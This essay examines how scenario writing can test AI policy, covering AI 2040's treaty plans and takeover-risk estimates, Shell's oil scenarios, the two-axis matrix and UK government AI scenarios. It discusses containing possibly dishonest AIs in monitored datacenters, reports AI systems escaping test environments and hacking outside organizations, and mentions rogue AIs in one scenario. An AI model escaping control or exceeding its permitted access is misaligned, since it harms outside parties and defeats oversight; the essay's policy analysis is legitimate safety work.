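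Lifland credits Plan D with 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A with a million. Computing power for safety rises from 500,000 H100-equivalent-years in Plan D to 100 billion in Plan A. Plan A's takeoff lasts only six times as long, so the extra time can't by itself explain a 5,000-fold increase in research. Most of the increase comes from assigning far more people and chips to safety each year. Lifland's table doesn't include a plan that combines a slow takeoff with Plan D's safety resources.

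Time also helps only if the AIs of the 2030s can be trusted to do useful research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone, but he thinks a few years might be enough with a billion honest, human-level AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people. Until anyone knows whether the AIs are honest, the plan relies on keeping them in guarded datacenters, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander says this would not work on a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops AI progress at the level of top experts. By 2040 the best AIs are aligned, and people start handing control to them.

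*AI 2040* gives a reason for each step in this chain, while *AI 2027* explains less about why its slowdown ending succeeds. Plan A still fails often by its authors' estimates, which give it a 70 to 81 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AIs. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent and compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone."

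### Would the signers have been safer anyway?

A world whose governments would sign Plan A may differ from a racing world in other ways that make it safer. If so, the treaty accounts for only part of the better outcome. The same selection problem arises when comparing people who take vitamins with people who don't. Those who take vitamins tend to be healthier partly because they also exercise more, so the comparison exaggerates what the vitamins do.

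AI 2040 has a supplement on the plan's assumptions, which Larsen recommends for telling the plan's hopes from its forecasts. The table below lists the main conditions the story depends on, with an assessment of whether each would also have to differ from conditions in a racing world for governments to choose Plan A.

| Background assumption | Would it have to differ? |
|---|---|
| **AI does not automate its own research before 2030** | No, but an agreement in 2029 comes too late without it |
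| **AI dominates the 2028 election** | Not in the story; in reality, concern would probably be greater |
| **The president accepts foreign inspectors and restrains the companies** | Yes |
| **China prefers a monitored slowdown to a race** | Unclear, since nobody makes China this offer in Plan D |
| **Monitoring devices are ready within one or two years** | Probably, because somebody must pay for them early |
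| **Countries can agree on whether thieves can steal new models** | Probably, because it takes better security and shared evidence |
| **Alignment takes more than a year but is solvable by 2040** | No, although leaders would have to believe it is hard |

The assumption about dates already looks doubtful. By November, Lifland and several colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the president who takes office in 2029 will be too late to stop the process. If the president still has this choice in 2029, AI will have advanced more slowly than they now expect, giving safety researchers extra years whatever the president decides.

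The president's attitude is harder to separate from the treaty. A president willing to let Chinese officials into American datacenters would presumably also hire AI experts, support safety research and listen to warnings, all of which would help even if China refused to sign. Public concern is hard to separate for the same reason, since voters who demand a treaty will probably also punish a company that releases a dangerous model.

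Strong government concern about AI could also undo parts of the plan. A reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues' launch post argues that a government convinced of the danger would not leave superintelligence to private companies, and that it already has the legal means to take them over. In Plan A the companies stay private, and dozens more join them at the frontier. The reader questions whether that arrangement is cotenable with the fear that produces the treaty. Plan B does include such a takeover, merging the American companies into a single project under the president.

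Selection can also make the treaty look worse than it is. Governments may sign because something frightening has happened, just as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. In July 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and hacked outside organizations. After OpenAI's incident, which involved the company Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. He therefore treats the choice of policy as depending on how dangerous AI has proved to be. The worlds that choose Plan A may have AIs that are more dangerous as well as governments that are better.

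One way to limit the problem is to keep the willing government and remove only the treaty. If China refused, a president who had wanted Plan A would be more likely to fall back on domestic regulation, as in C+, than to return to racing at full speed. Lifland gives C+ a 45 percent chance of avoiding takeover, compared with 25 percent for Plan D. Of the 47 percentage points between Plan A and Plan D, 20 would therefore come from having a government that regulates at all, and 27 from the treaty. The split is rough, because the president who chooses C+ may be less determined than the one who wanted Plan A, but 27 points is a fairer measure of the treaty's effect than the full 47.

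Kokotajlo has since told *Lawfare* that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China, because a deal is more likely once a good version of the rules is in force at home. In that case, the most believable route to Plan A goes through something like C+, and the world is already safer before anyone signs a deal.

How much selection matters depends on who is reading the estimates. A president who is ready to sign is already in a world with willing leaders and only needs to know how the treaty compares with the fallback. An activist pressing a reluctant government needs to know how Plan A would go if leaders adopted it without believing in it. Such leaders might underfund the inspectors or look for loopholes, so the activist should expect less than 72 percent.

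These plans took their letters from earlier ones that have the same ambiguity. Greenblatt (2025) described Plans A to E and estimated that takeover risk rose from 7 percent under A to 75 percent under E. His Plan A assumed strong international cooperation, while his Plan D had only a small team inside a company working on the risk. Plan E involved almost no effort, and his advice in that case was to build political will. Each plan described how much people cared as well as what they did, so the difference in risk can't be due to the policies alone.

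### Testing a plan by writing its success

*AI 2040* includes a story as well as a list of proposals because its authors believe most AI policies fail what they call scenario scrutiny. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes this test. A policy's supporter tries to write a detailed, plausible future in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone is ignoring their own interests. If the supporter can't, the policy is probably flawed.

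Many proposals run into trouble this way. Retraining programs helped workers in earlier waves of automation, but in a story where AI can do every office job and soon the manual ones too, the writer has to say what the workers retrain for. "Beat China to superintelligence" leaves open what the winner does during the months before China catches up. Making companies legally liable for harm might prevent some careless product releases, but it doesn't help OpenBrain's managers decide what to do about Agent-4 when DeepCent is two months behind.

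The test also changed Plan A. In a draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before AIs could take over coding. The authors noticed that much of the technology for checking such a pause did not exist, so they added a crash program to develop it. This changed what they wanted governments to do now. Someone arguing for a treaty in the abstract could easily have missed the problem.

A successful story shows that its writer could find a route from the policy to a good outcome, but someone could write an equally detailed story in which Plan A fails. The AI Futures Project compares a successful story to the blueprint a construction firm submits with a bid, which is reasonable to require but not a reason to award the contract. The project also warns that writing out a future makes it feel more likely, and that a plan should work in many futures besides the one in the story.

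Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that *AI 2040* exempts the hardest part from its own test. A stress test, he writes, "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends." This seems right about the president's decision, which *AI 2040* assumes, though it does so openly and puts the probability at 15 percent or less. The objection is more serious for the events after that decision, which *AI 2040* calls a prediction, because the Senate must approve formal treaties, Congress controls spending, and companies can sue.

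Friedman also doubts that any deal would be acceptable to both countries. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi reports a related objection, that China might accept equality but never an agreement that locks in American superiority. The plan's division of computing power and robots strengthens that objection, since it gives the United States 35 percent, China 20 and everyone else 45. Zvi replies that many agreements looked impossible until the need became great enough, and that both countries would gain a lot from this one. His reply shows that a deal could happen, but not that both countries would accept these terms.

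In the AI Futures Project's exchanges with readers, one of the method's authors accepts that a plan is weaker if it needs a major actor to behave against its incentives, but doesn't consider this fatal if the writer gives a reason to expect the behavior. By that standard, there is a reasonable case for expecting China's consent, but the American concessions need a better one.

### One country that keeps choosing well

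Alexander says the story follows the rule that America "makes only good choices" while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that serves their interests. Under this rule, the plan can't depend on China's goodwill. But the rule also makes the changed variable larger than one agreement in 2029, because for more than a decade, successive American governments must regulate well, share the wealth and resist the temptation to defect.

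Those governments would be under great strain. In the story, the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and the share of Americans with jobs falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. A dividend paid to every adult starts at $45,000 a year and reaches about $1 million by 2035. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts there is any realistic path to such growth. Slower growth might not hurt the case for the treaty, and would give governments less upheaval to manage. The dividend matters more than the growth rate, because without it millions of unemployed voters might turn against the agreement.

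Alexander expects readers to wonder where the political will comes from. AI 2040's answer is that trustworthy AI forecasters will advise voters and politicians and show them which policies work. This is similar to Veld's idea that good decisions spread once a government can consult an honest AI. It explains wise choices in the later 2030s, but not the ones that must be made before such advisers exist.

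Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, called the result selective optimism. According to Zvi, Ngo's criticism is that readers can't easily tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Others object that too many unlikely things go right. Zvi answers that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even less likely. That is true of any detailed story, for the reasons that applied to *AI 2027*, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Random surprises would help in some years and hurt in others. The many good American decisions in this scenario all push in the same direction, so they can change the outcome as well as make the story less likely.

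### If the agreement breaks down

An agreement signed in 2029 has to last about eleven years. Alexander points out that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia survived for decades before expiring in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Replying to a reader of Zvi's survey, a member of the AI 2040 team estimated about a 50 percent chance that Plan A's agreement dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040, and only about a 10 percent chance that a secret project reaches the level of top experts undetected in that time. By these estimates, open breakdown is more likely than successful cheating.

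Oddly, this estimate and Lifland's together imply that trying Plan A and failing is much safer than never trying it. Suppose the agreement fails half the time, and that there is no AI takeover whenever it lasts. For the overall chance of avoiding a takeover to be 72 percent, failed agreements would still have to avoid one 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent under Plan D. That may be reasonable, since an agreement that broke down in 2038 would leave behind years of safety research.

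Tom Davidson gives a reason to doubt this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study the fire. Plan A holds back software progress while companies go on building datacenters, so if the agreement collapsed, AIs could improve themselves much faster than in 2029. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world's AI computing power grows more than 200-fold, from roughly 280 million H100-equivalents at the start of the agreement to 60 billion in 2034.

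Kokotajlo guesses that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast. At that rate, a year-long takeoff would take about five weeks. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that cutting computing power tenfold slows an intelligence explosion sixfold. If adding computing power sped it up at the same rate, a hundredfold increase would shorten the year to about ten days. The danger of a breakdown therefore depends heavily on how much computing power speeds up AI research, which the authors are uncertain about.

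*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes two dangers besides chips. Companies must publish their new algorithms, including those the Consortium bans as too dangerous, so a country that left the agreement could use them almost immediately. Many more companies and countries would also be capable of starting an intelligence explosion by then.

"AI 2040" proposes "mutually assured compute destruction." New datacenters have switches that let either the United States or China destroy them. As a cruder safeguard, the United States builds its new datacenters in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. If the agreement fails, the owners would rather destroy their chips than lose them, which would leave the world with roughly the computing power it had in 2029. Kokotajlo believes this would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes on datacenters.

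It would deal with the chips reasonably well if both governments acted as intended, but nobody can destroy an algorithm that the whole world has read. Friedman also warns that hardware this easy to lose gives each side a reason to strike first during a false alarm. Davidson's criticism led Larsen to suggest another version of Plan A that would limit AI mainly by limiting computing power, which would leave less to destroy and be easier to enforce.

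Plan S may have the same weakness. A reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement pointed out that chip factories keep expanding during the halt, so a takeoff afterwards could be faster than one today. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are sympathetic to Plan S and that it might be better than Plan A, but they prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less alignment research done in the meantime. Their choice depends heavily on how long agreements last and what conditions each plan leaves behind when it fails.

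### The plans without a story

The scenario runs to 90 pages and follows Plan A year by year until 2040, but covers the alternative plans much more briefly. Once the intelligence explosion begins, *AI 2040* refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for Plan D and to its slowdown ending for Plan C. Those endings start in a different year and have their own assumptions, so they make poor controls for Plan A. Plan D comes closest to the no-policy reference cases used in climate research, but it also relies on *AI 2027*.

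Unequal detail can bias the comparison in either direction. Readers may find Plan A more believable because its detail helps them picture it, but they may also notice more of its faults because there is more to criticize. The authors could also fix gaps in Plan A that scrutiny exposed, as they did with the missing inspection technology, whereas Plan B went through fewer drafts.

Larsen acknowledges that no other proposal has a public scenario as deep, and he wants many competing ones. The proposals he lists include Plan S, international limits on chips, and a single world project to build advanced AI. He also invites people to keep most of Plan A and vary anything in the assumptions supplement. Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go on to war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. He cites the Japanese officers who rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942. In the rehearsal,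 an American ambush from the north wrecked their fleet, but they dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming.

The most useful entry on Larsen's list for judging the treaty is a version of Plan A that begins with domestic regulation. Its writer could tell the story up to the day of the signing and then write two continuations, one in which China signs and one in which it refuses. Both would have the same president, the same worried public and the same inspection technology, so the government's earlier decision to be careful could not explain a difference in their outcomes.

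## Shell's scenarios and the two-axis matrix

*AI 2040* changes something governments could choose to do. Corporate planners mostly write scenarios about things their company can't control, such as the price of oil, to find out whether its plans would still make sense if those things changed. To answer that, they seldom need to attribute each result to a particular change.

Royal Dutch/Shell made scenario planning famous because its planners warned of an oil shock before the 1973 one happened. The simpler method that later became standard crosses two uncertainties to get four stories. Shell's French subsidiary had tried such a grid in 1970 and found it of little use.

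### What was already settled

In the 1960s Shell planned with six-year forecasts that assumed the world would stay much the same. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the company replaced them. Pierre Wack, an economist, was then working for Shell's French subsidiary, which faced two large uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would open an oil market that favored national companies. Combining these gave four scenarios, but they helped managers little because the uncertainties were obvious and each scenario called for a strategy that conflicted with the others.

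Wack concluded that planners should separate the uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges will have extraordinary effects at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

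Shell's planners looked for the equivalent of that rain in the oil market. For each exporting country, they asked how much oil it had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground than to let inflation erode its money in a bank. Indonesia could have spent the money but lacked the oil. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the income, and the industrial countries' imports were about to grow faster than ever. The planners concluded that a disruption was nearly certain, but they did not know when it would come, how much prices would rise or how governments would react.

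Planners hold a predetermined element constant across scenarios because they have reason to expect it in all of them. Wack's team kept the oil disruption because they could find no believable way to avoid it. Veld, by contrast, kept the year 2027 to simplify the comparison.

They showed this to Shell's top managers in September 1972 with two families of scenarios. In the A family, the disruption arrives in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement, and the scenarios differ in how the world responds. In the B family, there is somehow enough energy, and managers could see what they would have to believe to expect business as usual. One of these, which became known as the "three-miracles" scenario, required large oil discoveries in every region at once, exporters willing to deplete their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.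 Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of yielding enough oil. If the chances in the four regions were independent, the probability of all four yielding enough was below 1 percent.

*AI 2027* also worked toward a chosen outcome in its slowdown ending, but it aimed to describe the most likely route there. Wack's team described the route to its chosen outcome to show that nobody should count on it.

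### What Shell did and did not anticipate

The planners foresaw that power would pass from the buyers of oil to the sellers and that prices would rise steeply. In one of the 1973 scenarios that the Harvard Business Review (2013) summarizes, prices spiral upward and producer governments nationalize the industry. The planners expected the shock in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Shell also issued six scenarios in January 1973 alone, and with so many, one is likely to come fairly close. Wack's team still deserves credit for foresight, because it had told managers that the A family of scenarios was the most likely.

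The warning had less effect than its later fame suggests. Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on the 1972 scenarios. He decided that a scenario would be "like water on a stone" unless it changed managers' picture of the world.

For 1973 the planners therefore made the disruption part of their standard scenario and added two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions. These delayed the shock by five years, about the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and by fifteen, about the time needed to pay it off. The planners used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not come. This is the closest Shell's early work came to a controlled comparison, because only the date of the shock changes and the result is the cost of Shell's own decision.

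### Four stories from two uncertainties

Peter Schwartz succeeded Wack at Shell and later co-founded the Global Business Network, a consulting firm, with Jay Ogilvy and others. *Scenarios* (Schultz, Crews and Lum, 2012) credits Ogilvy with developing the two-axis approach, which Schwartz popularized, and describes it as the most widely used way to build scenarios. *How to build foresight scenarios* (Nova, 2006) outlines the method's early steps, and *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a fuller version from a textbook by George Wright and George Cairns.

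Suppose a government is designing an AI safety agency for the 2030s. Its planners would go through these steps:

1. **Agree on the question and the period.** Here they ask what staff and powers the agency will need by 2040.
2. **List the driving forces.** These can be social, economic, political or technological, such as public opinion, chip supply, takeoff speed and the number of leading companies.
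3. **Set aside the predetermined elements.** Datacenters that are nearly finished will exist in every scenario.
4. **Rank the rest by importance and uncertainty.** Those that score high on both are the critical uncertainties.
5. **Choose two and define their extremes.** The planners pick a takeoff of one year or six, and one leading company or four.
6. **Write a story for each combination.** Each needs a sequence of events and reasons for what people do.

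| | **One leading company** | **Four equal companies** |
|---|---|---|
| **One-year takeoff** | The company's AIs speed up its research, and its lead becomes permanent. The agency has one company to inspect and almost no time | Stolen code keeps the four level. Each shortens its safety tests to stay in the race |
| **Six-year takeoff** | A government license keeps rivals out. The agency regulates the company like an electricity supplier | The companies copy one another's methods. An accident in the third year leads to common testing standards |

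The planners then look for measures that would help in all four worlds, such as hiring people who can test models, and adopt those first. Other measures would help in only some worlds. A system for companies to share accident reports, for example, is of little use when there is only one company. To decide whether to adopt these measures, the planners watch for early signs of which world is developing.

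None of this requires them to know whether takeoff speed or the number of companies adds more danger. If the government were considering a merger of the four companies, they would need to know this, because the government would be choosing a position on one of the axes.

Wack would probably not have expected scenarios to answer such a question. Futurescreening (2015) summarizes a study of his papers in which he distinguishes scenarios from sensitivity analysis, the practice of changing one number to see how the result responds. On this view, a single variable never changes alone in the real world. This is a good reason to let related variables change together, but doing so makes their effects harder to separate.

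### When the axes depend on each other

The matrix treats its axes as independent, but takeoff speed may affect the number of leading companies. If AIs improve their successors quickly, rivals may soon be unable to catch up with a company that starts three months ahead, whereas a six-year takeoff gives them time to do so. *AI 2027* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed about how strong this effect is.

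Under Wright and Cairns's test, the two factors are not independent if any of the four combinations is implausible, and planners should then merge them and choose another factor for the second axis. The test detects only the strongest dependence. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, four in five fast ones leave a single leader, and four in five slow ones leave several. A fast takeoff with a single leader and a slow takeoff with several then each have a probability of 40 percent, and the other two combinations have 10 percent each. All four are plausible, so the axes pass the test, but a government that gave the four scenarios equal weight would prepare far too much for the two unlikely ones.

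The less likely cells also need extra explanations. In the example, stolen code keeps four companies evenly matched during a fast takeoff, and a license protects one company during a slow one. The theft and the license are minor assumptions added only to fill the matrix.

The ranking in step four makes dependence between the axes more likely. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, notes in its guide to the method that drivers with many interdependencies often have a high impact. Planners who look for the most important drivers will therefore tend to pick ones that influence each other. The guide advises checking for this, but its sample axis has a related problem. The axis runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" of AI to "Slow, uneven adoption," so it combines speed and fairness and leaves no place for adoption that is rapid and unequal.

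### Neighboring and diagonal cells

A two-by-two matrix includes worlds where only one of the two changes is made, so a reader can in principle see what each change does alone and whether the two interact. Nobody wrote in-between worlds of this kind for *AI 2027* and Veld's scenario.

Only neighboring cells differ on a single axis. Comparing the top two cells shows the effect of having more companies during a fast takeoff, and comparing the bottom two shows the effect during a slow one. If the two effects differ, the axes interact. Readers will naturally compare the best story with the worst, but these are often in diagonal cells, which differ on both axes, so the comparison doesn't show how much each axis contributed to the difference in outcome.

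In practice, even adjacent cells differ in much more than the one axis that separates them. Moving from left to right in the top row adds three companies and a theft. In the bottom row, it adds three companies, removes a license and introduces an accident. The writer could just as well have given the accident to the licensed company. In Wright and Cairns's version, separate subgroups develop the stories, so two cells may also differ because one group was more optimistic than the other.

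Some planners want the stories to differ as much as possible. Serious Insights, a consultancy's website, advises choosing uncertainties that will drive "great, divergent stories." That is reasonable for a workshop that has to hold managers' attention. But stories meant to explain why outcomes differ work better when they are nearly identical, with the same people and the same accidents wherever the axes allow, even if this makes them dull.

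### What the four cells leave out

Roth and colleagues object that the ends of an axis often don't cover every possibility. They examine a matrix about digital technology in which one axis runs from laissez-faire government to "proactive" government, which leaves out central planning. The other axis contrasts two styles of management. If each of the four ends is treated as a separate yes-or-no question, there are sixteen combinations, and the matrix shows only four. The AI example has the same gap, since AI progress might stall before a takeoff. Roth and colleagues propose designs with more factors, which show the extra combinations but require planners to write more stories.

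Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, find that planners interpret the matrix in significantly different ways, even within the same school. For instance, a team may use the matrix to generate its scenarios or to present ones it has already developed. If it generates stories from the axes, it must write one for every cell, even when the result is strained. If it starts with well-researched stories, it can use the axes to orient readers, but the stories may differ mainly in ways the axes don't show. Anyone comparing two cells needs to know whether the stories came first, because if they did, the axes may have had little to do with the outcomes.

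### Do scenarios change people's judgment?

Shell's success in the 1973 oil crisis drew other companies to scenario planning, but nobody can observe how Shell would have done without its scenarios. Researchers have instead tested whether scenarios change people's judgments.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three workshops for American transport agencies that used scenarios built on two axes. The experts, who included executives and government planners, judged proposed investments such as highways and rail lines before seeing any scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one scenario to study, and presented all the scenarios later in the day.

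At an ocean port, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence for 198 of 285 judgments after seeing all the scenarios. Their average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. In two earlier experiments with students, confidence fell in one and rose in the other.

The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. After experts at the port studied a single scenario, 63 percent of the judgments they changed about investments useful in that scenario became more favorable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. Of the judgments they changed about investments wasteful in it, 69 percent became less favorable. In the workshop at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. After they had seen all the scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent.

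There was no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effects. The result for single scenarios has another weakness. An investment counted as useful if the experts in that group voted for it, so the people whose opinions changed also helped decide which changes counted as fitting the scenario.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to judge the same choice differently depending on its wording. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Together, the two papers suggest that scenarios can change what people recommend, but not that those recommendations turn out well decades later.

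Planners' views shape the scenarios too. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which researchers first showed managers, executives and students a biased view of the business world. That view could dramatically alter the scenarios participants developed. People at an AI workshop might choose different axes after an opening talk about a recent accident than after one about a medical breakthrough.

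### AI in Shell's 2025 scenarios

Shell still publishes scenarios, and AI now plays a large part in them. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) describes three. Surge and Archipelagos are exploratory: Shell starts from plausible assumptions and works out what could happen. Horizon is normative. It assumes that society tries to limit warming to 1.5°C and works out how that could be done, using steps that Shell considers technically possible but not necessarily plausible.

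In Surge, AI makes workers more productive and the economy grows strongly. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, a set of Shell slides (Wood, 2025), also allows for lost output as AI displaces some work. Growth and datacenters raise energy demand. AI also helps factories mass-produce energy equipment, including machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, according to a post on Shell's climate blog (Shell, 2025). In Archipelagos, disputes over trade and borders slow new technology. The world warms by 2°C by 2100 in Surge and by about 2.2°C in Archipelagos, even though Surge has faster growth.

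AI is present in all three scenarios, so its presence alone doesn't explain why Surge is cooler than Archipelagos. Surge also has different politics, and its consumers and businesses demand carbon-neutral goods. Some of these differences may follow from AI-driven growth, since richer people may care more about the environment, but others are separate assumptions. The two scenarios are like diagonal cells in a two-axis matrix, because they differ in both AI and politics. Shell has not published a scenario with Surge's AI and Archipelagos's trade disputes, which would help most in separating the two effects.

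Shell's forecasts for liquefied natural gas still include what Wack called predetermined elements. Annual supply reaches around 550 million tonnes by 2030 in all three scenarios, because export plants already under construction will open in each of them. Baystreet.ca's *Shell Sees LNG Boom Through 2030* quotes Shell's explanation that any differences until about then depend on project timelines, after which the scenarios diverge because they have different drivers.

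We can learn little about AI from the gap in warming between Surge and Archipelagos, as the 2026 edition shows. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) revises Archipelagos to include slower growth, more concern for energy security and less support for new low-carbon technologies. Warming in Archipelagos rises to 2.5°C, while Shell (2026), in a blog post on the new edition, still gives 2°C for Surge. The gap has grown from 0.2°C to 0.5°C in a year, mainly because Shell now expects trade disputes and security fears to have larger effects in Archipelagos, the scenario where AI matters less.

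## Government and think-tank sets: AI 2030 and Possible Futures

Shell's two-axis matrix handles only two uncertainties, but governments preparing for AI usually face more, including how capable AI will become, who will control it and how many jobs it will replace.

The UK's Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, each developed a long list of uncertainties about AI into five main published scenarios. Both wanted the scenarios to differ widely, which helps a government prepare for surprises but makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single factor.

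### From 32 combinations to five stories

The first British set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dates from 2023, when officials needed material quickly for that November's AI Safety Summit. With advice from more than 70 experts, they listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; how much people use AI; and geopolitics. They then defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. The Office calls this "unrealistically binary" but necessary to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

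The Office used general morphological analysis to narrow down the 32 possible combinations of these outcomes. In this method, analysts compare the outcomes two at a time, judge whether both could occur in the same world, and discard every scenario that contains an incompatible pair. Five uncertainties form ten pairs with four combinations each, which requires 40 judgments. That is more than the number of scenarios, but each judgment is much simpler than imagining a whole world. The method saves more work as the number of uncertainties grows, since nine uncertainties give 512 scenarios but only 144 judgments.

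The table below applies the check to three uncertainties. "Open models" are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The verdicts are illustrative, and most of the reasons come from the second edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

| | **A few companies control AI** | **Open models match closed ones** | **AI is insecure** | **AI is secure** |
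|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Possible: high costs may keep newcomers out | Likely: open developers have time to catch up | Possible: many weaker systems are hard to regulate | Likely: safety research keeps up |
| **Fast progress** | Likely: it takes vast amounts of data and computing power | Doubtful: the leaders pull ahead | Likely: safety research falls behind | Doubtful: safety research would have to speed up too |
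| **A few companies control AI** | – | – | Possible: outsiders can't inspect the models | Likely: closed models have more safeguards |
| **Open models match closed ones** | – | – | Likely: anyone can remove the safeguards | Doubtful, although more people can test the models |

An analyst who rules out the bottom right-hand cell, where AI is both open and secure, loses two of the eight possible worlds, one with slow progress and one with fast. With five uncertainties, the analyst would lose eight of the 32. Every open world left in the set would be dangerous, and readers may think the scenarios have shown that openness causes danger, even though the analyst assumed this by excluding the cell.

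In the first edition, the checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The two scenarios with the most open access score 1 and 2 out of 5 for safety, while the three with the most restricted access score 4 or 5. Either the checks or the vote removed the scenarios that were both open and safe, so readers can't use these five to separate the effects of access from those of safety.

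The same problem affected the public workshops the Office commissioned. Participants preferred the AI Disappoints scenario, and some considered it ideal because it combined high safety with tight constraints. They might have been just as happy with high safety alone, but no scenario clearly offered that.

### Scores from 1 to 5

The 2026 edition scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, which in principle allows 15,625 combinations. The Government Office for Science updated four of the five earlier scenarios and replaced the fifth with a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth, rather than choosing a new set from all these combinations. Even the lowest capability score, 1, describes AI substantially better than that of 2026.

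| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the narratives' headings. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3, so a one-point difference shouldn't carry much weight.

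The Office originally treated job displacement as part of the uncertainty about use. It separated the two in response to reviewers' comments, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. A single axis would have put Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy close together, since both have high adoption and the same capability. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most companies automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new work.

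The Office also moved constraints, such as shortages of chips and data, from the access axis to the capability axis, because they affect capability more directly. The old access axis ran from scarce inputs and control by big companies to plentiful inputs and open models, so it had no place for a world with scarce chips and open models, such as Open Frontier. But two scenarios can now have the same capability score for different reasons.

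### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

Slow Burn and Open Frontier look like a natural test of the effect of open models. Both score 1 for capability and describe nearly identical AI, which writes almost all code but is still worse than people at open-ended work, negotiation and forming relationships. In both, the stock market corrects in 2028 and companies cut safety research. Yet Slow Burn is fairly calm, while in Open Frontier rogue AIs cause service outages and criminals launch cyberattacks that run by themselves for weeks.

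| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Do open models explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | 3: open models are catching up | 5: open models nearly match closed ones, and China supplies most of the world | They are part of the change, along with China's rise |
| **Security** | 4: defenses mostly keep pace | 2: attackers are usually ahead | Partly, but rivalry between states also drives attacks |
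| **Adoption** | 1: companies give AI little autonomy | 3: AI often has wide access and autonomy | Partly, because open models are cheap to adapt; milder public opposition is a separate assumption |
| **Job displacement** | 1: mostly junior roles | 3: significant layoffs in exposed sectors | Partly, through higher adoption |
| **Global cooperation** | 3: rivalry without serious escalation | 2: two hostile blocs and conflict in East Asia | Mostly no, since the conflict helps open models to spread |

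The last row shows the most serious obstacle. Progress slows in Slow Burn because of limits on computing power, data and current model designs, and in Open Frontier because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. The shortage pushes businesses toward open models, which need less computing power. The same international tensions also drive state cyberattacks, so the conflict helps cause both the spread of open models and the insecurity.

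Open models may still do harm in this scenario, since anyone can remove their safeguards. But if a government compared the two scenarios and banned open models as a result, the conflict would remain, and the ban could achieve less than the government hoped.

### Changing only the open models

The missing scenario would begin as Slow Burn does. When the market falls in 2028, a leading American company can no longer afford its next training run. Its founders publish their best model for anyone to download, because they would rather give it away than sell it to a rival. Chips and data are as scarce as in Slow Burn, for the same reasons. There is no conflict in East Asia, and voters dislike AI just as much. By 2030, open models are about as good as closed ones.

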